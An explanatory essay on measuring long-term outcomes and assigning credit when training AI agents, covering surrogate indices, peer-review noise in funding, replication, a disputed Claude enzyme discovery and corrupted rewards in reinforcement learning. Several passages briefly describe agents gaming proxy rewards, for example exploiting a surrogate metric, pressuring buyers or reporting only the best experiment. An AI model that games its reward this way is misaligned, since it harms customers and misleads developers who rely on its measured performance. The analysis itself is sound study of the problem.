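Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. Several counties had evaluated the programme by randomised experiment, and researchers had followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

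Athey and her colleagues then set aside the late results for Riverside's 5,445 participants and tried to recover the effect from early ones. They learned how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict nine-year employment from 13,725 people in three other places, without using any information about who had received training there. The number of quarters of early data made a large difference:

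| Early data used | Effect on early employment itself | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.4 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 0.6 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the effect measured over nine years. Extending the early employment effect unchanged over all nine years would have nearly doubled the estimate, because Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly and their advantage faded. The index corrects for this by using what usually happens later to people with similar early records.

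The abstract gives the reduction in standard errors as 35%, but the detailed results imply a reduction of 50%, from 1.2 to 0.6. In either case, the estimate predicted from eighteen months of data was more precise than the one obtained by waiting nine years.

But a precise estimate from the index could still be wrong. With one quarter of data, the index gave an effect of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, so an analyst would have confidently ruled out the true effect. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they already had the nine-year results. They also used those results to test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable from about the fifth quarter. Comparability failed a statistical test at six quarters, although the index still worked. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data could establish only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4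 points.

As a remedy, they propose a shared library that records which early measures have matched late results for each kind of programme. The next job-training scheme could then rely on six quarters of data because that was enough in earlier schemes.

Surrogate estimates have been less accurate elsewhere. Across nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, they were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method the economists used. The economists suspect that the early data missed some of the ways the programmes worked and that the prediction models were biased. Although biased, the surrogate estimates were more precise than those from the actual late outcomes, with standard errors 52% as large on average. Treating such estimates as a cautious lower bound would be unsafe for an action that improves the early measure without improving the outcome.

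### When more meetings mean fewer sales

An action can improve an early measure that really does predict the outcome, and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose the agent stops inviting buyers politely to a second meeting and starts pressing them. The effect on 1,000 leads might be as follows:

| Kind of buyer | Leads | Who meets | Sales if polite | Sales if pressing |
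|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 250 | Meets either way | 100 | 85 |
| Reluctant | 200 | Meets only if pressed | 20 | 14 |
| Unwilling | 550 | Never meets | 55 | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 if polite, 450 if pressed | 175 | 154 |

Under the polite approach, 40% of buyers who hold a meeting sign, as do 10% of the rest. These rates match the company's old records. The surrogate index applies them to the 450 meetings that pressing produces and predicts that the closing rate will rise from 17.5% to 23.5%, but it actually falls to 15.4%.

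Meetings still predict sales after the change, since 22% of the buyers who meet sign, compared with 10% of the others. A developer who checked only that correlation would find nothing wrong. Most of the error comes from confounding. Keenness leads buyers both to meet and to sign, and pressing a reluctant buyer into a meeting doesn't make her keen. If pressing had only added meetings, sales would have stayed at 175 instead of rising as predicted, but it also annoyed buyers, so sales fell.

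A second early measure, such as how many buyers stop replying after the meeting, might have revealed this. Athey and colleagues give a similar example about clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time visitors spend on the website as a second measure would reduce the bias.

Such reversals occur in real products. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, their account of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but above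 the comparison group's after three months.

Most of the experts nevertheless considered reversals rare, and thought published work exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft once searched its experiments for a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The experts expected reversals mainly after changes to content quality or some changes to prices, and in games that push players to spend more until they leave. The last case resembles a sales agent that pressures its buyers.

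Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance has limits. Few companies publish systematic evidence on how effects change over time. Companies also usually stop an experiment early if it is going badly, so the long experiments are not a representative sample.

### How often early and late decisions agree

Netflix has published one of the larger comparisons. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. They used 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, each of which the company had compared with a control group. Their surrogate index used only early values of the outcome itself, a design they call an auto-surrogate.

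The two readings agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was positive, negative or not significant. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day readings found no significant effect, so always predicting "not significant" would have matched them about 79% of the time. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that 86.5% of the early readings were not significant, compared with 79% of the late ones, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

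If the index had been used to decide which changes to launch, 79% of the launched changes would also have had a significant benefit at 63 days (the precision). The launches would have included 65% of the changes with a significant benefit at 63 days (the recall) and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

Faster tests may be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the missed changes, and two-week tests would allow a much larger increase. The calculation assumes that extra tests cost little and that additional ideas would be as good as the current ones.

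Netflix's task was easier than the sales company's, however. Its outcome was a daily average over 63 days, and the index included data from the first 14 of them. A sale happens once, so no part of it can be measured early.

### Choosing an early measure

Experts at the workshop found simple auto-surrogates hard to beat, except for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings. For these, a company has to find other signs of intent, and it usually has several to choose from. For example, the sales agent's developers could count replies, which are frequent but only loosely related to sales, or requests for a draft contract, which are rarer but much closer to a sale.

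Which is better depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of an early measure as the correlation between an action's estimated effect on that measure and its true effect on the late outcome. This works out as

quality = r / √(1 + v).

Across many experiments, r is the correlation between the true effects on the early measure and the true effects on the outcome. The noise ratio v is the variance of the chance error in one experiment divided by the variance of the true effects on the early measure. As the experiment gets larger, v falls.

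Suppose r is 0.5 for replies and 0.9 for contract requests, and in a small experiment the noise ratio v is 1 for replies and 9 for contract requests. The quality is then 0.35 for replies and 0.28 for contract requests, so the developers should use replies. With ten times as many leads, both noise ratios fall by a factor of ten. The quality rises to 0.48 for replies and 0.65 for contract requests, so the developers should use contract requests instead.

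Once some sales have come in, the developers can combine them with the early measure. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives the weights for such a combination, which Netflix has used for its own experiments. The more cases an experiment has, the more weight the real outcome should get, and in an extremely large experiment the early measure should get none. A good early measure also makes many small experiments worthwhile, whereas with a poor one it is better to run fewer, larger experiments.

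All of this requires knowing how effects on the early measure relate to effects on the outcome, and the best evidence for that is past experiments that ran long enough to record both. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has measures. Even then, simply comparing the estimated effects can mislead. If one arm has, by chance, more keen buyers, it will have more meetings and more sales, so the two estimates will move together even when the action affects neither. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment in half and comparing the estimated effect on meetings in one half with the estimated effect on sales in the other.

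Tripuraneni and colleagues had 307 past experiments from a recommendation system, but the sales company would need five years to complete one experiment on a 2-point effect. It would therefore have to learn from ordinary sales records, where keen buyers are more likely both to take meetings and to buy, even if the meetings have no effect. In a 21-month experiment on the number of ads at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

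An agent's own learning makes past experiments go out of date faster. The workshop's participants generally agreed that an index works only for actions similar to those it was learned from. One participant gave the example of a team that finds activity at day 7 predicts activity at day 60. The team might then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would break the relationship. Training an agent to raise the index leads it to search for actions like this.

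Weekly retraining also changes what a long experiment measures. If the developers spend six months comparing leads that the agent handles with leads that it doesn't, they will measure the combined effect of 26 versions. To measure the effect of one version, they would have to keep it running unchanged on some of the leads until those deals had closed or failed.

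## Funding decisions and research results

An agent gets even fewer outcomes in research than in sales, and the first, the funding decision, depends on experts who often disagree. Suppose a research institute has an agent that drafts 20 grant proposals a year and plans the experiments in those that are funded. A funder's panel takes months to accept or reject each proposal. The experiments in accepted proposals succeed or fail over the next few years, and other researchers use or ignore the findings later still.

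The agent's choices can affect the funding decision and the research results separately. A clearer summary may persuade the review panel without changing the experiment. A better control group may keep the experiment from failing, even if no reviewer noticed it.

### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, has twice tested whether two committees would accept the same papers. As in grant review, a few experts have to choose among far more submissions than they can accept, although conference papers describe finished work rather than plans.

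*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) looks back at the first test, which the programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two groups. They split the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Each group then judged the 170 papers independently. Four papers dropped out, and the decisions on the other 166 were as follows:

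| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. About half the papers that one committee accepted were ones the other rejected.

The organisers repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, this time without telling the reviewers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and rerunning the process would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

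If an agent earns a reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, roughly one paper in four would have earned the opposite reward from another committee. This includes about half of the accepted papers and about one in six of the rejected ones. The correlation between the two committees' decisions in 2014 was 0.33, so even someone who knew each paper's exact chance of acceptance could have explained only a third of the variation in decisions. The other two-thirds came from which committee reviewed the paper.

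Each committee agreed with 82% of the other's rejections but only 51% of its acceptances. This difference arises because rejections were more common, so it doesn't show that the committees were better at recognising bad papers than good ones. A lottery would have produced agreement on 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances, and in both cases the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from the lottery's rate to 100%. The same effect may partly explain a similar result for grants. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert reviewers did no better.

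Acceptance decisions are noisiest for borderline papers. If a paper's chance of acceptance is q, two committees will reach opposite decisions with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when q is 10% and 50% when q is 50%. An improvement is also most likely to change the decision when a paper is borderline.

For example, suppose a better description of the methods raises a proposal's chance of funding from 40% to 50%. The institute submits one proposal with the better description and a similar one without it. There is a 30% chance that only the better proposal is funded (0.5 × 0.6) and a 20% chance that only the worse one is (0.4 × 0.5). So when only one is funded, it is the worse one in two cases out of five. Detecting this improvement reliably requires about 390 proposals per arm, by the sample-size formula given earlier, which would take the institute 39 years.

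These errors would average out over enough proposals, because the panel a proposal gets doesn't depend on how the agent wrote it. More proposals would not remove the effect of preferences that most panels share. If panels generally prefer safe projects, the agent will learn to propose them.

### Grant panels

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research. Pier and colleagues recreated its review process with 43 reviewers in four panels and gave them 25 real applications. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about what score a given list of strengths and weaknesses should receive.

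In an earlier paper on these panels, Pier and colleagues found that discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. If an agent's developers saw a panel reach consensus, they could therefore easily overestimate how reliable the decision was.

All 25 applications were eventually funded, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so none was really poor. Elena Erosheva and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that reviewers who don't agree at all within such a narrow range of quality can still agree usefully over the full range of applications. Pier's result is therefore a poor guide to how panels treat weak proposals, though it may indicate well how they would treat an agent's proposals once it writes strong ones.

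Studies of other funders report more agreement between reviewers. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals rather than from reviewers or chance. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement on proposals to a European Union research scheme, even before the reviewers met to discuss them.

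Averaging several reviewers helps. If r is the intraclass correlation for one reviewer, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.3, this is 0.56 for three reviewers and 0.81 for ten. The institute could pay ten outside experts to score each draft, which would give the agent a much steadier signal than a single yes or no. But the agent would then be learning from expert opinion, which Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. A panel's decision has the same drawback. A grant is a real outcome for the institute's finances, but the decision to award it rests on what some experts thought of the science before anyone had done the research.

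Knowing more about the reviewers probably won't remove much of the noise. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found that most of the effects on agreement were small. Some disagreement is also useful. The *Registered report protocol* for the study notes that no reviewer can know a whole field, so reviewers with different expertise will notice different things.

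### Whether panels can predict influence

Reviewers could disagree about individual proposals and still tend to favour those that turn out well. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) provides the best evidence that they do favour them. It covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among researchers with similar track records, grants with review scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work.

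Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2016 and came to a less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top fifth, because the NIH now rejects most applications outside that range, and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they followed the NeurIPS papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores were correlated with later citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones.

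These findings are compatible. Citations vary so much between grants that a 15% difference that is detectable across 130,000 grants would not be detectable across 20. A panel may also be able to separate weak proposals from strong ones but not to rank the strong ones.

It's also unclear how well citations measure the value of research. A well-known laboratory may attract both good scores and citations because of its name, and adjusting for past publications may not remove all of this effect. Li and Agha could study only funded grants, so they could not tell what the rejected proposals would have produced.

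*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded applications, out of 2,063 submitted. Applications with better average scores went on to get more citations, but the amount of disagreement between reviewers made no detectable difference. So the institute would have little reason to reward its agent when reviewers disagree, in the hope that such proposals are the risky ones that occasionally succeed.

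### What a funding line can identify

Comparing funded researchers with unfunded ones exaggerates what the money does, because panels try to fund those who would have done well anyway. Economists get round this by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line. If c is the lowest score that wins a grant and Y is later output, the estimate is

E[Y | score just above c] − E[Y | score just below c].

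The method, called regression discontinuity, works because scores are noisy. If the funding line is at 70, a proposal that scores 71 gets the money and one that scores 69 does not, but the panel could easily have reversed the two scores. Applicants just above and just below the line should therefore be about equally good. Funders sometimes make exceptions, in which case the economist divides the gap in output between the two groups by the gap in the share of applicants funded. Gordon and colleagues made the same correction for people in the test group who never saw the ad.

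In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that a standard NIH grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the figure measures the effect of an NIH grant compared with the next-best source of funding. The effect compared with no funding would be much larger.

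Grants can have larger effects on other outcomes. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol and colleagues found that young researchers in the Netherlands who scored just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much funding over the following eight years as those just below it. This was partly because unsuccessful applicants stopped applying. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found that an early-stage grant from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a small firm's chance of later raising venture capital.

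Missing out on a grant can even seem to help a scientist's later work. Yang Wang and colleagues, in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), compared young NIH applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by more than 10%. However, the near-miss applicants who stayed later wrote papers with more impact than the winners did. Some of this difference is selection, since those who left were probably weaker on average, but Wang and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an advantage.

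All of these studies measure the effect of the grant, but the institute's agent chooses what to write in a proposal, not whether to fund it. A comparison at the funding line uses proposals of similar quality, so it removes the differences that the agent's writing makes. To measure the effect of a sentence, the institute would have to vary it among otherwise similar proposals and compare how often the panels fund them.

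If the sentence affects research only by helping to win the grant, the institute can multiply the sentence's effect on funding by the grant's effect on publications. For example, if the sentence raises the chance of funding by 2 percentage points and a grant adds one publication, the sentence adds an average of 0.02 publications. But detecting a 2-point effect takes nearly 10,000 proposals per arm, 25 times as many as the 10-point effect above. The multiplication fails if the agent changes the research plan as well as the wording, because a better plan may produce better research regardless of who funds it. The effect of a grant may also differ between an applicant near the funding cutoff and one whom every panel would fund.

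### Why an experiment comes out negative

An experiment can fail because the hypothesis was false, because somebody carried it out badly, because the measurements were too crude, or because of bad luck. Suppose the agent picks hypotheses that have a 30% chance of being true. The laboratory carries out 80% of experiments properly. A proper experiment detects a true effect 70% of the time, and any experiment without a real effect to detect gives a false positive 5% of the time. For simplicity, a botched experiment counts as having none. Out of 1,000 experiments, the results would be:

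| Situation | Experiments | Positive | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis, done properly | 240 | 168 | 72 |
| True hypothesis, botched | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| False hypothesis | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| All | 1,000 | 206 | 794 |

The hypothesis was true in 129 of the 794 null results, or 16%. The laboratory botched 57 of those experiments. Nobody made a mistake in the other 72, but either the samples happened not to show the effect or the effect was too small for the instruments to detect reliably.

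An agent may have chosen well even if the hypothesis it tested was false. If one hypothesis had a 30% chance of being true and the next best had 20%, the agent was right to test the first, even though such a choice will be wrong seven times in ten. A null result can also be valuable if it stops the laboratory from spending another year on a dead end. An agent rewarded only for positive results would learn to avoid such tests and to propose hypotheses that everyone already believes.

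The final result alone does not show which part of the process went wrong. To check the execution and the measurement, the laboratory can run the experiment on a positive control, a sample in which the effect is known to exist. If the experiment misses the effect there too, one of those two steps is probably at fault. To judge the agent's choice of hypothesis, the laboratory needs to test some of the candidates that the agent passed over as well.

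### What replication adds

If another laboratory repeated the 206 positive experiments under the same conditions, about 98 of the 171 true findings and about two of the 35 false ones would come out positive again. A finding that comes out positive twice is therefore about 98% likely to be true, up from 83% after one positive result.

A failed replication is much less informative. It raises the chance that the finding is false only from 17% to 31%, because true findings often fail to replicate too. If the developers took back the agent's reward after every failed replication, they would mostly be punishing it for true findings.

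Real replications have gone worse than this calculation suggests. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Of the original experiments, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. In 2021, Timothy Errington and colleagues reported that when they repeated 50 cancer biology experiments, the typical positive effect was 85% smaller than in the original.

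One reason is that journals prefer striking results, and results that owe something to luck are more likely to look striking. An agent that runs many experiments and reports the best one creates the same bias by itself. Errington's team originally planned to repeat 193 experiments, but none of the published papers contained enough detail to do so without asking the original researchers for help. An agent that logs every command and setting could make its work much easier to repeat, at least the parts done on a computer.

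Repeating an experiment shows whether its result is reliable, but not who deserves credit for thinking of it.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had asked about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

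One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA next to one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, has a similar layout. The company called the new systems ARTs. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. Nobody yet knows what ARTs do, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

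Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. According to his account in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude regularly and shared with it drafts of Mestre's dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. The group had also analysed the 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used as evidence, and had told Claude the results. Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

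Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see those transcripts. The company described Claude's key contribution as identifying the array and a partner protein. Mestre said his group had identified both more than a year before. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, told the newspaper that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years.

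Mestre has since narrowed his claim. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

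The two sides agree more than they seem to. Mestre's group could have found the systems first even if Anthropic's agents learned nothing from the group. Shipman's statement supports the group's claim to have been first, but it isn't evidence about what information reached the model.

Claude could also have learned something useful from public sources. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* mentions a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described one of these enzymes and the non-coding DNA beside it. In 2023, a company Mestre had advised filed a patent application that included the enzymes he had found, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Anthropic's denial covers private conversations but not documents like these.

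Transcripts cannot settle how much any of this mattered, because they record only what the agents did with the knowledge and instructions they had. Each possible influence needs its own comparison:

| Possible influence | Comparison that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Mestre's unpublished work | The same model, trained without it |
| The scientists' instructions | The same search with other prompts and starting examples |
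| The scientists' judgement | Outside biologists rank the agents' reports without knowing which one Anthropic chose |
| Claude's ability to notice anomalies | Ordinary repeat-finding software on the same DNA |
| Luck | The same search, run many times |

Most of these are feasible because a database search, unlike a sale or a grant decision, can start again from the same point, and this one took less than a day. If ten repeats all found ARTs, the model and its instructions would reliably produce the discovery, whereas if only one did, luck would have played a large part. Anthropic gave the agents five reverse transcriptases as examples but, as The Irish Times notes, has not described its exact prompts, which outsiders would need in order to run the search themselves.

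Retraining the model without Mestre's material would cost far too much, and an older model that predates his conversations would be a poor substitute because it would probably be less capable. Anthropic could instead search its training data for distinctive passages from his drafts. Finding none would largely answer his main worry, while finding some would show that the model could have learned from him, but not that it needed to. Another test would be to plant artificial repeats beside unrelated genes and see whether the agents notice them as often as the repeats in ARTs. If they did, noticing the repeats in ARTs probably didn't require knowledge of his work.

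How much credit the agent deserves depends on the purpose of assigning it. For training, it doesn't matter that the agent was second, because if nothing from Copenhagen reached the model, the choices that led it to ARTs would be just as useful for finding undiscovered systems. For biology, the agents' contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Anthropic had never run the search. Mestre's group already had a draft manuscript, so the agents may have brought the finding forward by only months.

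## How noisy or biased credit slows learning or reverses it

An agent can change its policy only according to the credit it estimates, and the estimate has three parts:

estimated effect = true effect + bias + noise.

Noise is the error in a credit estimate that comes from which cases happened to be observed. It is as likely to give an action too much credit as too little, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of outcomes n grows. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data.

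The sales company has one problem of each kind. Its new follow-up rule raises the closing rate by 2 points, and in a randomised test the only error is noise. Demonstrations lower the closing rate by 2 points, but the company's ordinary records show a gain of 12.4 points, because the agent gave most demonstrations to strong leads. The chance of getting the direction of the effect wrong is as follows:

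| Leads per arm | Randomised test of the follow-up rule | Ordinary records on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 38% | 98% |
| 300 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1,200 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 4,800 | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

With enough leads, the randomised test almost never misleads the company, while the records almost always do.

### How much noise slows learning

The company gets 600 leads a quarter, enough for 300 in each arm. Once those deals have closed or failed, the estimated gain from the follow-up rule has a standard error of 3.2 points. The true gain is 2 points, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 26% of the time.

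Suppose the company tests a different change every quarter and keeps the change if leads that got it closed at a higher rate than leads that didn't. Half the changes raise the closing rate by 2 points and half lower it by 2 points. With perfect information, the company would keep only the good changes and gain an average of 1 point a quarter. Because the tests are noisy, it keeps 74% of the good changes and 26% of the bad ones. Its closing rate still rises, but by an average of 0.47 points a quarter, about half as fast as with perfect information.

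Smaller effects slow learning much more. If each change is worth only half a point either way, the tests are right 56% of the time, and the company gains 0.03 points a quarter instead of the 0.25 it would gain if the tests were always right. Cutting the effects to a quarter of their size cuts the gain to about a fifteenth. An agent that has already made the obvious improvements will mostly have small ones left to find.

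Updating the agent more often may not speed up learning. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how firms and other organisations learn from experience, warn that frequent small changes tend to produce random drift, because each change alters the situation before anyone has understood the last one. Making fewer changes gives better evidence about each, but the organisation learns nothing about the changes it never tries.

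### When only the winners count

The company could be stricter and adopt a change only if it passes the usual 5% significance test. With 300 leads per arm, the follow-up rule passes only if its estimated gain is at least 6.2 points. That is more than three times the true gain, so the company would adopt the rule only when it greatly overestimates the gain.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two measures of this problem. The Type S (sign) error rate is the chance that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. After one quarter, the test of the follow-up rule has a power of about 10%. Significant results have the wrong sign 5% of the time and are on average 3.8 times the size of the true effect. If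 the company collected enough leads for 80% power, significant results would almost never have the wrong sign and would be 12% too large on average.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 Americans, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research on births suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

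Lewis and Rao note that successful advertising tests also overstate returns on average. Their typical campaign, tested on 200,000 people, would pass a one-sided significance test about a quarter of the time. By their figures, the tests that passed would show an average return of about 170%, when the true return is 25%.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures don't help in designing or interpreting studies, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds the smallest effect that would matter. If the sales company required evidence of a gain above 1 point, the follow-up rule would need an estimated gain of 7.2 points to pass. The company would adopt fewer useless rules but take even longer to find good ones.

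Choosing the option with the best measured result tends to exaggerate its benefit, even without a significance test. Suppose the agent tries ten wordings of the follow-up email on 60 leads each and adopts the one with the highest closing rate. If all ten wordings have a true closing rate of 17.5%, the rate measured for the top one will typically be about 25%. If one wording is actually 2 percentage points better than the others, it will come top less than one time in five. *A graphical exploration of power, type S, and type M errors* quotes Ron Kohavi, an expert on online experiments, who calls this exaggeration the winner's curse.

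The noise in each of these estimates was initially unbiased. The bias came from keeping the high estimates and discarding the low ones. A training method that uses every outcome avoids this error, but developers can reintroduce it by releasing the best-scoring of several trained versions and treating its score as accurate.

### When the reward favours the wrong action

More records only make the company more certain that demonstrations help. The 95% confidence interval for the apparent effect of demonstrations runs from 7.9 to 16.9 points after 1,000 leads, and from 11.0 to 13.8 points after 10,000.

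Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when a faulty reward merely slows learning and when it reverses it. They consider a language model trained with GRPO, where a checker sometimes rewards bad answers and rejects good ones. Let J be the share of good answers that earn the reward minus the share of bad answers that earn it. If p is the model's probability of giving a bad answer, training changes it at the rate

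dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. Bad answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

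A sales agent is rewarded for making a sale, but good actions often fail to produce one and bad actions sometimes succeed. J is the sale rate after the better action minus the rate after the worse one. For the follow-up rule, J is 19.5% − 17.5%, or 2 percentage points, so the agent learns to prefer the better action. But when it already chooses that action half the time (p = ½), it learns about 39 times more slowly than with a perfect checker. Demonstrations are worse than the standard follow-up, yet in records that leave out the strength of each lead, they earn a sale 22.4% of the time, compared with 10% for the standard follow-up. J is therefore −12.4 points, and by the same equation, an agent trained on those records would move towards the harmful demonstrations more than six times as fast as towards the helpful follow-up rule. The equation was made for tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly,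 so these speeds are only illustrative, but a negative J would still push a sales agent towards the worse action.

Rad and colleagues also predict that if J is positive, a model will eventually become as accurate as it would with perfect rewards. Experiments with wrong answer keys give mixed support for this. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but a Llama model learned the wrong maths answers nearly as fast as the right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. When half the answers were wrong, training methods designed to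 improve on GRPO still did 3.1–7.3% worse than ordinary GRPO with clean data.

This is probably partly because a wrong answer key produces the same error every time. In Rad's model, each reward is wrong by chance, and training can go on indefinitely. When the key is wrong for a problem, one wrong answer is always rewarded and the right answer never is. J is then negative for that problem, even if it is positive for most others. Similarly, a sales agent could get better at selling to most buyers while learning to treat one kind of buyer badly.

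Human ratings can contain both random error and bias. Developers often use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and scores the agent. Neural networks can often learn well despite a good deal of random error in such ratings. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters who share conditions lean the same way on certain kinds of question, the reward model will learn that bias. Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't reliably remove it.

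### Policies that hide their own mistakes

An agent that believes demonstrations more than double the closing rate will start giving them to every lead. The company will then close 15.5% of its leads, compared with 16.2% when only half got a demonstration and 17.5% if none did. The policy is self-confirming because the new records contain no leads without a demonstration, so the agent cannot use them to learn that demonstrations do harm.

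The company is unlikely to notice the damage in its overall results. To reliably detect a fall in its closing rate from 16.2% to 15.5%, it would need about 43,000 leads from before the change and another 43,000 from after it, and each set would take 18 years to collect. Other things would also have changed the closing rate by then.

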